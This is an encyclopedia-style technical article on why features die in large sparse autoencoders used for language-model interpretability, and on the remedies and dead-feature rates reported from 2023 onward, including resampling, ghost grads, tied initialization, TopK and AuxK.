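# Dead features in large sparse autoencoders

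## Why features die, and the first remedies, 2023 to April 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are called features, and ideally each one stands for a single concept, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Many features instead stop responding to any input, and researchers call these dead. A dead feature takes up memory and computing time but contributes nothing. The problem grows with the size of the autoencoder. The largest one that Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024 had 34 million features, and about 65% of them were dead.

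### What a sparse autoencoder computes

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector x. The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is probably because of superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find those directions. It has more features than the model has neurons, and it must reconstruct x from only a few of them at a time.

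Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which detects a pattern, a decoder vector dᵢ, which writes the pattern back, and a bias cᵢ. All features share a further bias b. In the 2023 version the autoencoder computes

zᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

fᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) = max(0, zᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here zᵢ is the pre-activation, fᵢ is the strength with which the feature fires, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each dᵢ has length one. Training lowers the loss

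‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every bit of feature activation, and so keeps most features at zero on any given token. The full set of features is the dictionary.

### How a feature dies

Training changes a weight only if the loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to it. Suppose a feature has encoder vector (1, −1) and bias −2, b is zero, and the data consist of the inputs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The pre-activations are −3, −1 and −1. ReLU turns all three into zero, and its slope at negative values is also zero, so no gradient reaches the encoder vector or the bias. The decoder vector's gradient is proportional to f, which is zero too. The feature's weights therefore don't change, even if the autoencoder rebuilds (2, 1) badly in a way this feature could fix.

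A dead feature could become active again if a change in the shared bias b shifted its pre-activations enough, or if a new kind of input produced a positive one. But training doesn't optimize for either, so in practice the feature stays dead.

The same algebra shows how a feature gets there. Write r for the residual x − x̂, the part of the input that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. When a feature does fire, the loss changes with f at the rate

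λ − 2 r · d

If the example's bias is raised to −0.5, the feature fires on (2, 1). Let the residual on that input be (1, 0) and λ be 0.5. If the decoder vector is (1, 0), the loss changes at a rate of −1.5 as the activation increases, so training strengthens the feature. If the decoder vector is (0, 1), the rate is +0.5, and training weakens the feature every time it fires. A random direction in a space of 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the residual, so a new feature usually starts out much closer to the second case. Its decoder vector has to turn towards a direction that reduces the error before the penalty stops the feature from firing.

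Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan wrote in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, that the L1 penalty kills off features "before they find a useful direction". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, had already seen an extreme case while repeating the 2023 work for *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). His first few autoencoders had too high a penalty, and almost all their features died. Bricken and colleagues also saw the number of dead features vary with the choice of optimizer, and listed a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and long training among the causes.

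### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron middle layer of a one-layer transformer. During training, they gave dead features new weights.

They did this at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. A feature counted as dead if it had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million vectors at 8,192 per step. They then measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one of these inputs for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss.

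They scaled the drawn input to length one and used it as the feature's new decoder vector. They set the encoder vector to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of live features' encoder vectors, and set the encoder bias to zero. Finally, they reset the Adam optimizer's running statistics for each weight they had changed.

This puts the feature where r · d is likely to be large, so it has a fair chance of staying active despite the penalty. The short encoder vector makes it fire weakly at first, so it disturbs working features less.

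Bricken and colleagues found that resampling dead features worked better than leaving them alone or giving them new random weights. It lowered the total loss and produced more features that looked interpretable. They cautioned that their changes to the autoencoder had accumulated over months and could interact, and that they were offering intuition and anecdotes rather than rigorous ablations. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. Training ran for a million steps, but the last resampling came at step 100,000, so features that died after that were not resampled.

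In the run they studied most closely, with 4,096 features, 168 (about 4%) fired on none of 100 million examples.

### Features that almost never fire

Another 292 features in that run, about 7%, fired, but on fewer than one example in a million. Bricken and colleagues called such features the "ultralow density cluster", density being the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires. In another of their runs, a histogram of densities has two humps, one around one in 100,000 and the other around one in ten million. A human reader could make sense of almost all the features in the upper hump but almost none in the lower one. More of the lower group died with longer training, and Bricken and colleagues called some of these features "de facto dead", although a count of dead features would miss them.

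The number of features that appear dead depends on the size of the sample. Later papers usually call a feature dead if it doesn't fire for ten million tokens. If firings are independent, a feature that fires on average once every ten million tokens has about a 37% chance of staying silent that long, so it can appear dead in one sample but not in another.

In a replication, Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, using 2 billion tokens. None of the features was dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing these features reduced the share of the model's performance that the autoencoder preserved only from 92% to 91%. The 60% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 7%, because Nanda's cut-off for "ultralow" was a hundred times higher and the dictionary was four times larger. Nanda also resampled by drawing new random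 weights, the method that Bricken and colleagues had found inferior.

Oddly, the encoder vectors of these rare features nearly all pointed in the same direction. Of the rare features, 97.5% had an encoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder vectors had no such common direction. The same encoder direction appeared in a second autoencoder with a different random seed. When Nanda forced the weights to stay orthogonal to that direction, a new cluster formed around a different one.

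A reader commenting on Nanda's post suggested that these features were still dying. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so they change more slowly as it fires less often, and going from very rare to dead could take an enormous number of steps. All such features would drift towards whatever direction makes ReLU output zero on nearly all the data, which would explain why they share one. Nanda found this persuasive, but it fits poorly with one observation from the same run. After about 1.6 billion tokens the rare features began to fire more often, and if they were dying they should have kept getting rarer.

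Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed a more specific mechanism in February 2024. Some transformer neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset, so once the autoencoder subtracts the shared bias b, each of them gives the encoder almost the same nonzero number on every input. A weight of the opposite sign on such a neuron acts like a negative bias. When training pushes a useless feature's activation down, it lowers the real bias and also builds up these weights, while the weights on all other neurons shrink towards zero. Failed features therefore converge on one encoder vector, and their decoder vectors stay close to random because they never come to represent anything. Anthropic presented this as a potential account, with some of its implications confirmed on larger models. If it is right, the L1 penalty produces ultralow density features as well as dead ones, and a remedy that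 only lowers the count of dead features may leave much of the waste in place.

### Ghost grads

Resampling acts on dead features a few times per run. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed a method that gives them a gradient at every step. They called it ghost grads, and it works by adding a term to the loss:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the residual r and the reconstruction loss.
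2. Run it again using only the dead features, here meaning those that have not fired for two million tokens. Replace ReLU with the exponential function, so that their joint output is g = Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) dᵢ.
3. Scale g to half the length of r.
4. Compute the squared error between r and the scaled g.
5. Rescale this error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

Training treats the scale factor in step 3 and the ordinary loss in step 5 as constants.

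The exponential is there because it is positive everywhere and slopes upward everywhere. At a pre-activation of −3, ReLU has a value of zero and a slope of zero; the exponential has a value of about 0.05 and a slope of the same size, so a gradient gets through. Step 3 keeps the ghost output smaller than the residual it is supposed to match. Training can then usually reduce the error by making the output larger, which means raising the pre-activations until the features fire under the ordinary ReLU as well. Meanwhile the decoder vectors turn towards the residual, much as resampling would have pointed them. (OpenAI's later AuxK loss keeps the idea of training dead features on the residual.)

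Anthropic reported that autoencoders trained with ghost grads had very few dead features, often none, and did as well as or better than resampled ones with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute. Jermyn and Templeton argued that it could still be more efficient overall, because the fraction of dead features rises with the size of the autoencoder and could easily pass 50% in very large ones, even with resampling. At 50%, an autoencoder half the size with ghost grads has as many live features as the full-sized one with resampling and uses about the same compute. Above 50%, ghost grads uses less. The argument depends on features revived by ghost grads being as useful as any others.

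The case for ghost grads weakened within a month. In the February issue, Tom Conerly disclosed a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads had been applied to the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Some of the benefit had therefore come from applying the extra loss to features that did not need reviving, and nobody could explain why that helped. Conerly also reported that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models but had so far made little difference on larger ones, where dead features mattered most.

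Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate ghost grads and found that they did worse than resampling. The team improved them by multiplying the extra loss by the proportion of dead features. This corrects a flaw in the original recipe, in which steps 3 and 5 fix the total size of the ghost term however many features are dead, so if only one is dead, the whole term acts on it. With the correction, ghost grads became competitive with resampling, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

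By then Anthropic had also dropped ghost grads. In the March 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues explained that several of their earlier interventions no longer brought a meaningful improvement after bug fixes and other changes to training. Notes on the January and February posts about ghost grads now refer to that reversal.

### The April 2024 recipe

Conerly, Templeton and colleagues published the new setup in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It uses neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, with ten million samples as the test. Its main differences from the 2023 version are these:

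| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder at the start | random, independent of the decoder | the decoder's transpose |
| Biases at the start | shared bias b at the geometric median of the data | all zero |
| Subtraction of b before encoding | yes | no |
| Length of decoder vectors | fixed at one | free, and part of the penalty |
| L1 coefficient λ | one value per run | rises from zero over the first 5% of steps |
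| Learning rate | decay tried, no gain found | falls to zero over the last 20% of steps |
| Dead features | resampled four times | no treatment |

The loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Once the decoder vector's length ‖dᵢ‖ is free to vary, the penalty has to include it. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making its activations tiny and its decoder vectors long. Anthropic believed this was the most important of the changes, but all of them were meant to lower the loss. The team had not ablated every choice and published no test of which ones kept features alive.

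The mechanism of feature death suggests some possible explanations. If a feature's encoder vector is a copy of its decoder vector and the biases are zero, the feature fires only on inputs that have a positive dot product with its decoder vector. As long as the autoencoder's output still falls short of the input, r · d then tends to be positive when the feature fires. Because λ also starts at zero, the first gradients strengthen the feature. In the 2023 setup, the penalty applied from the start to a random pair of vectors. The warm-up gives features time to learn a direction before the penalty reaches its full size. Dropping the subtraction of b also removes the constant inputs that, according to the February account, acted as an extra negative bias on failed features.

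Anthropic had scaled the recipe to "single digit millions" of features without issues, on transformers of various sizes. At large dictionary sizes, the 2023 setup had often produced a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones. However, the April post does not break down dead features by dictionary size, and its table of detailed results covers only runs with 131,072 features on one-layer and four-layer models.

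The team warned that, with this initialization, the reconstruction loss at the start of training rises with the number of features and "may cause problems" for a large enough dictionary. In a rough calculation with zero biases and random directions, each feature fires on about half of all inputs, and m features with decoder vectors of length s, in a space of n dimensions, rebuild on average ms²/2n times the input. For n = 1,000 and the suggested length of 0.1, the output matches the input at 200,000 features and is five times too large at a million. The residual then points away from the input, r · d turns negative for most features that fire, and the first gradients push those features down instead of up. Shorter decoder vectors would reduce the overshoot, but Anthropic was still choosing their length "in an unprincipled way", anywhere from 0.05 to 1.

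## The 34-million-feature dictionary, May 2024

In April 2024 Anthropic described a recipe that left fewer than 1% of features dead. About 65% of features were dead in the dictionary it published in May, its largest so far. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders, previously tried mostly on small language models, would also work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They largely did. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, and another fired on errors in computer code. The paper covers the dead features, a side result, in three sentences.

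### Three dictionaries for one model

Anthropic trained the autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It is smaller than the layer of neurons Anthropic had used in 2023, so training on it takes less compute. The team also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. They used the April loss with an L1 coefficient of 5, tried a narrow range of learning rates and kept the one that gave the lowest loss. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The team counted dead features at the end of training on the usual sample of ten million tokens.

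| Features | Share dead | Live features implied | Features trained per live feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 2.9 |

The live counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The paper itself gives about 12 million for the largest dictionary. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) quotes a dead rate of 64.7%, but this is 22 million dead features divided by 34 million, so it is probably no more exact than 65%.

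From the second dictionary to the third, the width grew eightfold but the number of live features grew only about 4.3-fold. Of the 29.4 million features that the team added, about 9 million (31%) ended up alive. Similarly, quadrupling the width from the first dictionary to the second gave about 2.7 times as many live features. In both steps, the number of live features grew as roughly the 0.7th power of the width. Three points are too few to establish a rule, but they show no sign of a sudden breakdown between 4 and 34 million features, and dead features were already a serious problem at 4 million.

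### No published diagnosis

That is hard to reconcile with the April post, in which Anthropic reported no issues at "single digit millions" of features. The under-1% figure may have come from smaller dictionaries or smaller transformers.

Templeton and colleagues refer readers to the April recipe for details of their method, so the 34-million-feature run probably used neither resampling nor ghost grads, but they never say whether they tried to revive features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which still uses the run as its example of wasted capacity, wrongly credits the Sonnet paper with ghost grads, which were introduced four months earlier.

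The paper doesn't explain the dead rates either. Templeton and colleagues wrote only that they expected improvements in training to reduce the number of dead features. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) described a method that left only 7% dead in a dictionary of 16 million. Templeton and colleagues did not include dead features in their long list of limitations. They did write there that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, and that finding them with current methods would take more compute than training Sonnet had. They suggested cheaper autoencoders and autoencoders that learn from less data as remedies, but not keeping more of the existing features alive, which would also have helped.

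Two parts of the set-up could have contributed. One is the initialization, which Anthropic had already said might be a problem at large sizes. By the rough calculation given earlier for the April recipe, the largest dictionary's initial outputs would have been 32 times as large as the smallest one's, unless the team made the largest dictionary's decoder vectors nearly six times shorter. The paper does not give their length.

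The other is the amount of training data. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a wider dictionary and a longer run. The team trained many autoencoders with different numbers of features and steps, found the combination with the lowest loss at each budget, and used the trend to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. As budgets grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Each step uses new data, so a larger dictionary trained by this rule gets less data per feature. Yet the team also argues that if learning a feature requires a certain number of examples of its concept, the data should grow in proportion to the number of features.

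Anthropic did not publish the length of the Sonnet runs, but with the April defaults of 200,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, an autoencoder sees about 820 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens appears about 68 times in that run, and only about three times before the L1 penalty reaches full strength. A feature that could have represented this concept gets very few examples before the penalty starts pushing it towards zero.

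Templeton and colleagues tested neither explanation. They chose their training settings by the loss, which was a poor indicator of dead features here. Across the three Sonnet dictionaries, the larger ones reached a lower loss but had a higher share of dead features, even though the team had found that dictionaries with a low loss tend to have fewer.

### What the dead features cost

An autoencoder computes every feature's pre-activation on every token, whether or not the feature fires. About 65% of the compute in the largest run therefore went to features that were dead by the end. This is an upper limit on the waste, since some of them may have been useful before they died. Training a dictionary of 11.7 million features, all alive, for the same number of steps would have taken about a third of the compute. The waste is mostly limited to training, because anyone can delete the dead features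 afterward without changing the output on any token where they would not have fired.

The dictionary also covers fewer concepts than its size suggests. To find out which concepts had features, the team gave Sonnet a prompt ending in a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature fires on, and a human rater judged whether the explanation described that concept specifically. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

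Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often the concept appears in the training data. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and estimated each one's frequency by searching for the name in text similar to the training data. The estimates are imperfect, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb, but the pattern was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

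When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. Rescaling by total size would have separated the largest and smallest dictionaries' curves by a factor of about 2.8. This is good evidence that the number of live features determines coverage and that the dead ones added little.

If the same rule held for a dictionary with 34 million live features, the threshold would fall to about once in 34 million tokens. The dead features therefore most affect concepts that occur between once in 12 million and once in 34 million tokens. The paper applies the rule to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens and concludes that finding a feature for it would take on the order of a billion live features. If the number of live features kept growing as the 0.7th power of dictionary size, reaching a billion would require a dictionary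 of nearly 20 billion features, most of them dead, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other features. For example, two broader features, one for a large city that isn't a capital and one for New York State, together identify New York City. Some of the additional live features in larger dictionaries are more specific versions of existing ones. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other additions seem to represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features that has no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

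It is also unclear whether reviving the dead features would have produced features for the missing boroughs. Under the April defaults, a concept that occurs once in 34 million tokens appears about 24 times in a whole training run. A revived feature might not learn the concept from so few examples, and might instead learn a narrower version of a common one.

### Dead or merely rare

The team used a sample to decide which features were dead. The rarest concepts that the largest dictionary covers reasonably well occur about once in a sample of that size, so the choice of sample could have a large effect on the number of features counted as dead.

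As an illustration, suppose a concept occurs on average once in 12 million tokens, and its feature fires exactly once each time. In ten million tokens, the expected number of firings is 10/12, or about 0.83. If the occurrences are independent, the number of firings follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

e^(−10/12) ≈ 0.43

The feature works perfectly, yet it has a 43% chance of being silent throughout the sample and counting as dead.

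At the middle dictionary's threshold, about once in 2.7 million tokens, the same calculation gives a chance of under 3%, and at the smallest dictionary's threshold, less than 0.01%. A sample of fixed size therefore misclassifies more working features as dead as dictionaries grow and represent rarer concepts. This could explain some of the rise from 35% to 65%. The 35% itself is much harder to explain this way, unless the middle dictionary had many features far rarer than its threshold.

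Assuming that occurrences are independent may understate the problem, because rare subjects tend to come up several times in one document and then not at all in millions of others. If the concept in the example always appeared in groups of five, the groups would be 60 million tokens apart on average. The chance that the concept never appeared in a sample of whole documents would then rise to about 85%.

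Two other considerations suggest that most of the silent features really were dead, or nearly so. First, features usually fire on more than their central concept, so a feature for a rare concept may fire much more often than the concept occurs. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responds weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. Second, with just under 300 active features per token, ten million tokens would produce nearly three billion firings, an average of almost 90 for each of the 34 million features. For 22 million working features to stay silent, the firings would have to be distributed very unevenly.

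Some unevenness in how often features fire is normal, however. Ayonrinde found that firing rates in autoencoders released by OpenAI roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common item is about a tenth as frequent as the tenth. The least used features fired even less than the law predicted, and Ayonrinde suggested that they were slowly dying, much as the reader of Nanda's post had proposed. If the Sonnet dictionary contains such features, some of its silent features could still fire occasionally without representing any rare concept.

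A larger sample would better distinguish rare features from dead ones. Over 100 million tokens, the number Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, the feature in the first example would have about a 0.02% chance of never firing. Templeton and colleagues published only the count for ten million tokens, and outsiders can't repeat it on a larger sample because Sonnet is proprietary. The 65% therefore includes an unknown number of features that can fire but didn't in the sample.

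Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the previous year from fully explaining neural networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cited a growing need to catch and investigate misaligned behavior.

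## TopK and AuxK, and how far they solved the problem, June 2024 onward

In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead. Their paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, combined an activation rule called TopK, an initialization much like Anthropic's, and an extra loss called AuxK that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. TopK was the main proposal, but Gao and colleagues attributed the low number of dead features to the initialization and AuxK.

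### The TopK rule

With an L1 penalty, the number of active features depends indirectly on λ, and researchers have to find a good value by trial and error. TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed in 2013, sets the number directly. The autoencoder computes every feature's pre-activation, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the pre-activations are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the activations are 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. This keeps the activations sparse without a penalty, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

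TopK removes one cause of dead features, the sparsity penalty that constantly pushes down every feature that fires. But a feature outside the top k gets no gradient, just as a feature below zero gets none under ReLU, so a feature that never reaches the top k never changes. In a dictionary of 2 million features with k = 32, the average feature fires on about one token in 65,000.

### Tied initialization and AuxK

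OpenAI initialized each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, then trained the two separately. Anthropic had published the same idea in April. With this initialization, TopK selects the features whose decoder vectors are most closely aligned with the input. Using those features tends to reduce the error, so training strengthens them.

TopK also avoids the overshoot that Anthropic had warned about, because only k features fire at the start, however large the dictionary is.

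AuxK deals with features that die anyway. During training, a feature counts as dead once it has gone ten million tokens without firing. On each token, AuxK adds four steps:

1. Compute the residual r = x − x̂ left by the ordinary reconstruction.
2. Find the dead features with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
3. Use only these to rebuild the residual: r̂ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ.
4. Add α‖r − r̂‖² to the loss, with α typically 1/32.

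Suppose the residual is (0.1, 0.8), and the only dead feature has decoder vector (0, 1) and pre-activation 0.3. Its attempt at the residual is (0, 0.3), which leaves (0.1, 0.5), so the auxiliary loss is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The loss changes with the activation at the rate

−2 (r − r̂) · d = −2 × 0.5 = −1

or about −0.03 after weighting by 1/32. Training therefore raises the activation, and would go on raising it up to 0.8 if it saw only this input. It also turns the decoder vector slightly towards (0.1, 0.8), and changes the encoder vector so that the feature responds more strongly to similar inputs. Once its pre-activation is among the k largest on some token, the feature fires in the ordinary way and is alive again.

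AuxK resembles ghost grads but needs much less compute. It adds about 10%, because the encoder has already calculated every pre-activation. Unlike ghost grads, it doesn't use an exponential, and OpenAI's code sets negative activations to zero. A dead feature with a pre-activation of −0.3 would therefore get no gradient from AuxK either, which is why the method can fail on data that are far off center.

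### Which remedy deserves the credit

OpenAI tested AuxK and tied initialization on GPT-2 small, an old and much smaller language model, using autoencoders with 2 million features and k = 32. With neither remedy, up to 90% of the features were dead. With either or both, the number of dead features spiked early in training and then generally fell. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to the combination, and reports that AuxK removes almost all dead features by the end of training. It plotted the effect of each remedy alone but did not state the final percentages.

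TopK can't explain why so few features died, since the run with up to 90% dead features used it too. The ReLU autoencoders that OpenAI trained for comparison also had few dead features, about as many as the TopK ones or fewer. But the tied initialization helped them too, as did resampling dead features four times on GPT-2 small and warming up the L1 penalty on GPT-4. The main comparisons also used dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 features, so they give little evidence of how ReLU would do with 16 million.

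Tied initialization was probably not enough either. Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries seem to have used it, yet 35% and 65% of the features in the two larger ones were dead. AuxK is therefore the most likely reason for the difference at large sizes, but this is only an inference by elimination, and the learning rate may also have contributed. OpenAI noticed that lower learning rates also reduced the number of dead features, but did not test this systematically.

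### Sixteen million features against 34 million

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports 7% dead features, which implies about 15 million live features in OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million. The difference in size explains some of the gap in dead rates, but probably not much. If Anthropic's live count grew smoothly between its two larger dictionaries, an Anthropic dictionary of 16 million features would have had about 7 million live ones, a dead rate of 57%.

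This comparison is not a controlled test of AuxK, because the two companies' setups differed in other ways. OpenAI took activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, while Anthropic took them from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The companies also trained their autoencoders on different text. OpenAI fixed the number of active features on every token, whereas Anthropic used a sparsity penalty that let the number vary.

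Training length may matter more than any of these. OpenAI trained on 40 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as a run with Anthropic's April defaults. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would appear about 3,300 times in OpenAI's run, compared with 68 times in a run with those defaults. If Anthropic used the same defaults for Sonnet, training on more data might have prevented many of its features from dying, without a new loss term.

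After 40 billion tokens, the 16-million-feature autoencoder had still not reached convergence, the point at which further training hardly lowers the loss, but OpenAI lacked the compute to continue. A longer run might have lowered the 7% too, since the number of dead features on GPT-2 small generally kept falling after the early spike.

OpenAI also measured how the training needed for convergence depends on dictionary size. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew as roughly the 0.65th power of the number of features, so doubling the dictionary from 16 to 34 million would take about 57% more tokens. OpenAI notes that this trend must break at some size, because otherwise the number of tokens each feature learns from would shrink towards zero, but does not give that size. The 7% of features that were dead at 16 million is therefore encouraging for a dictionary of 34 million, but we can't assume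 the same share there.

### Later recipes

Anthropic's next published recipe, from January 2025, instead uses JumpReLU, an activation rule that sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. It includes two measures against dead features.

The first is a small cost for every feature that does not fire on a given input:

λₚ Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ) ‖dᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the feature's threshold, and λₚ is only 0.000003, because nearly every feature is inactive on nearly every input and the penalties add up. Anthropic called this loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features". Unlike AuxK, it doesn't use the residual, so it pushes an inactive feature toward firing whether or not that would improve the reconstruction. The other loss terms have to make the feature useful.

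Anthropic's second measure was to set each feature's bias at the start of training so that about 10,000 features fire on every input, whatever the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 34 million, each feature would initially fire about once in 3,400 tokens, often enough to learn something. This also keeps the initial output from growing in proportion to the dictionary, which happened under the April recipe. The sparsity penalty now rises over the whole of training instead of the first 5%. Anthropic said it had not extensively ablated these choices, and it didn't report what share of features died, so the post doesn't show how the recipe compares with AuxK.

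Google DeepMind also trained Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of open autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, without an auxiliary loss. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), DeepMind relied on tied initialization and on warming up both the learning rate and the sparsity penalty.

### Dead rates with and without an auxiliary loss

Elsewhere AuxK became a common choice, and in some later experiments most features died without it. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports dictionaries of 16,384 features for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. After 50 million tokens without the auxiliary loss, 61% to 83% of the features were dead, depending on the layer. With the loss, about 0% of features were dead in a dictionary four times as large. On Gemma-2-2B, another open model, 54% to 69% were dead without the loss.

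That paper proposes scoring each input by its angle to the encoder vector instead of by the dot product, so that vector length no longer matters. On Gemma, this change reduced the share of dead features to 0.1% or less without an auxiliary loss, but on Qwen it left 28% to 72% of features dead.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested AuxK on TopK autoencoders trained to explain the results of medical searches. The training data were embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. The autoencoders already had tied initialization. With 9,216 features on Google's Gemini embeddings, AuxK reduced the share of dead features from 29.4% to 0.4% at k = 64, and from 14.1% to 2.0% at k = 128. Allowing more active features also helped, and only 4.1% were dead at k = 256 without AuxK.

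A low dead count doesn't always show that AuxK was needed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that at most 3 of 16,384 features were dead at any recorded checkpoint in autoencoders trained with a version of the AuxK loss. But the loss is inactive when no feature is dead, and it was inactive at all but the last two of those checkpoints.

The published rates also rest on different definitions of dead:

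| Features | Trained on | Remedies | Dead | Silent for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | Claude 3 Sonnet | April recipe | about 65% | 10 million tokens |
| 16 million | GPT-4 | tied initialization, AuxK | 7% | 10 million tokens |
| 2 million | GPT-2 small | none | up to 90% | 10 million tokens |
| 16,384 | language-model activations | version of AuxK | at most 0.02% | 10 million activations |
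| 9,216 | Gemini embeddings, k = 64 | tied initialization | 29.4% | the training set, about 246,000 texts |
| 9,216 | Gemini embeddings, k = 64 | tied initialization, AuxK | 0.4% | the training set, about 246,000 texts |

The two runs in the table with rates below 1% have dictionaries roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times smaller than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is half the size of Anthropic's. No run in the table uses AuxK at 34 million features.

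AuxK can also leave features in a state between dead and alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on artificial data built from 16,384 known concepts. Two of the designs they trained are variants of TopK. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between inputs, and Matryoshka also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own.

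When only 15 features were active on average, both designs, especially Matryoshka, had more dead features despite an auxiliary loss. These features did fire occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window for counting a feature as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that training had settled into poor local minima, solutions that no small change improves. The rule for counting dead features may also contribute, because a single firing takes a feature off the dead list, and the auxiliary loss then doesn't apply to it until another full window has passed.

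Using a separate auxiliary loss for each part of the Matryoshka dictionary reduced the number of dead features but did not eliminate them. In the same benchmark, dead features were not a problem for autoencoders trained with an ordinary L1 penalty and no auxiliary loss, as long as the penalty increased gradually. This is consistent with what Anthropic found in April with small dictionaries.

### Live features and useful features

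A live feature is useful only if it comes to represent something. OpenAI listed as a limitation that many of the activations it sampled at random, especially from GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that a feature did not fire for one clear concept. It hoped that better techniques and larger scale would fix this. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

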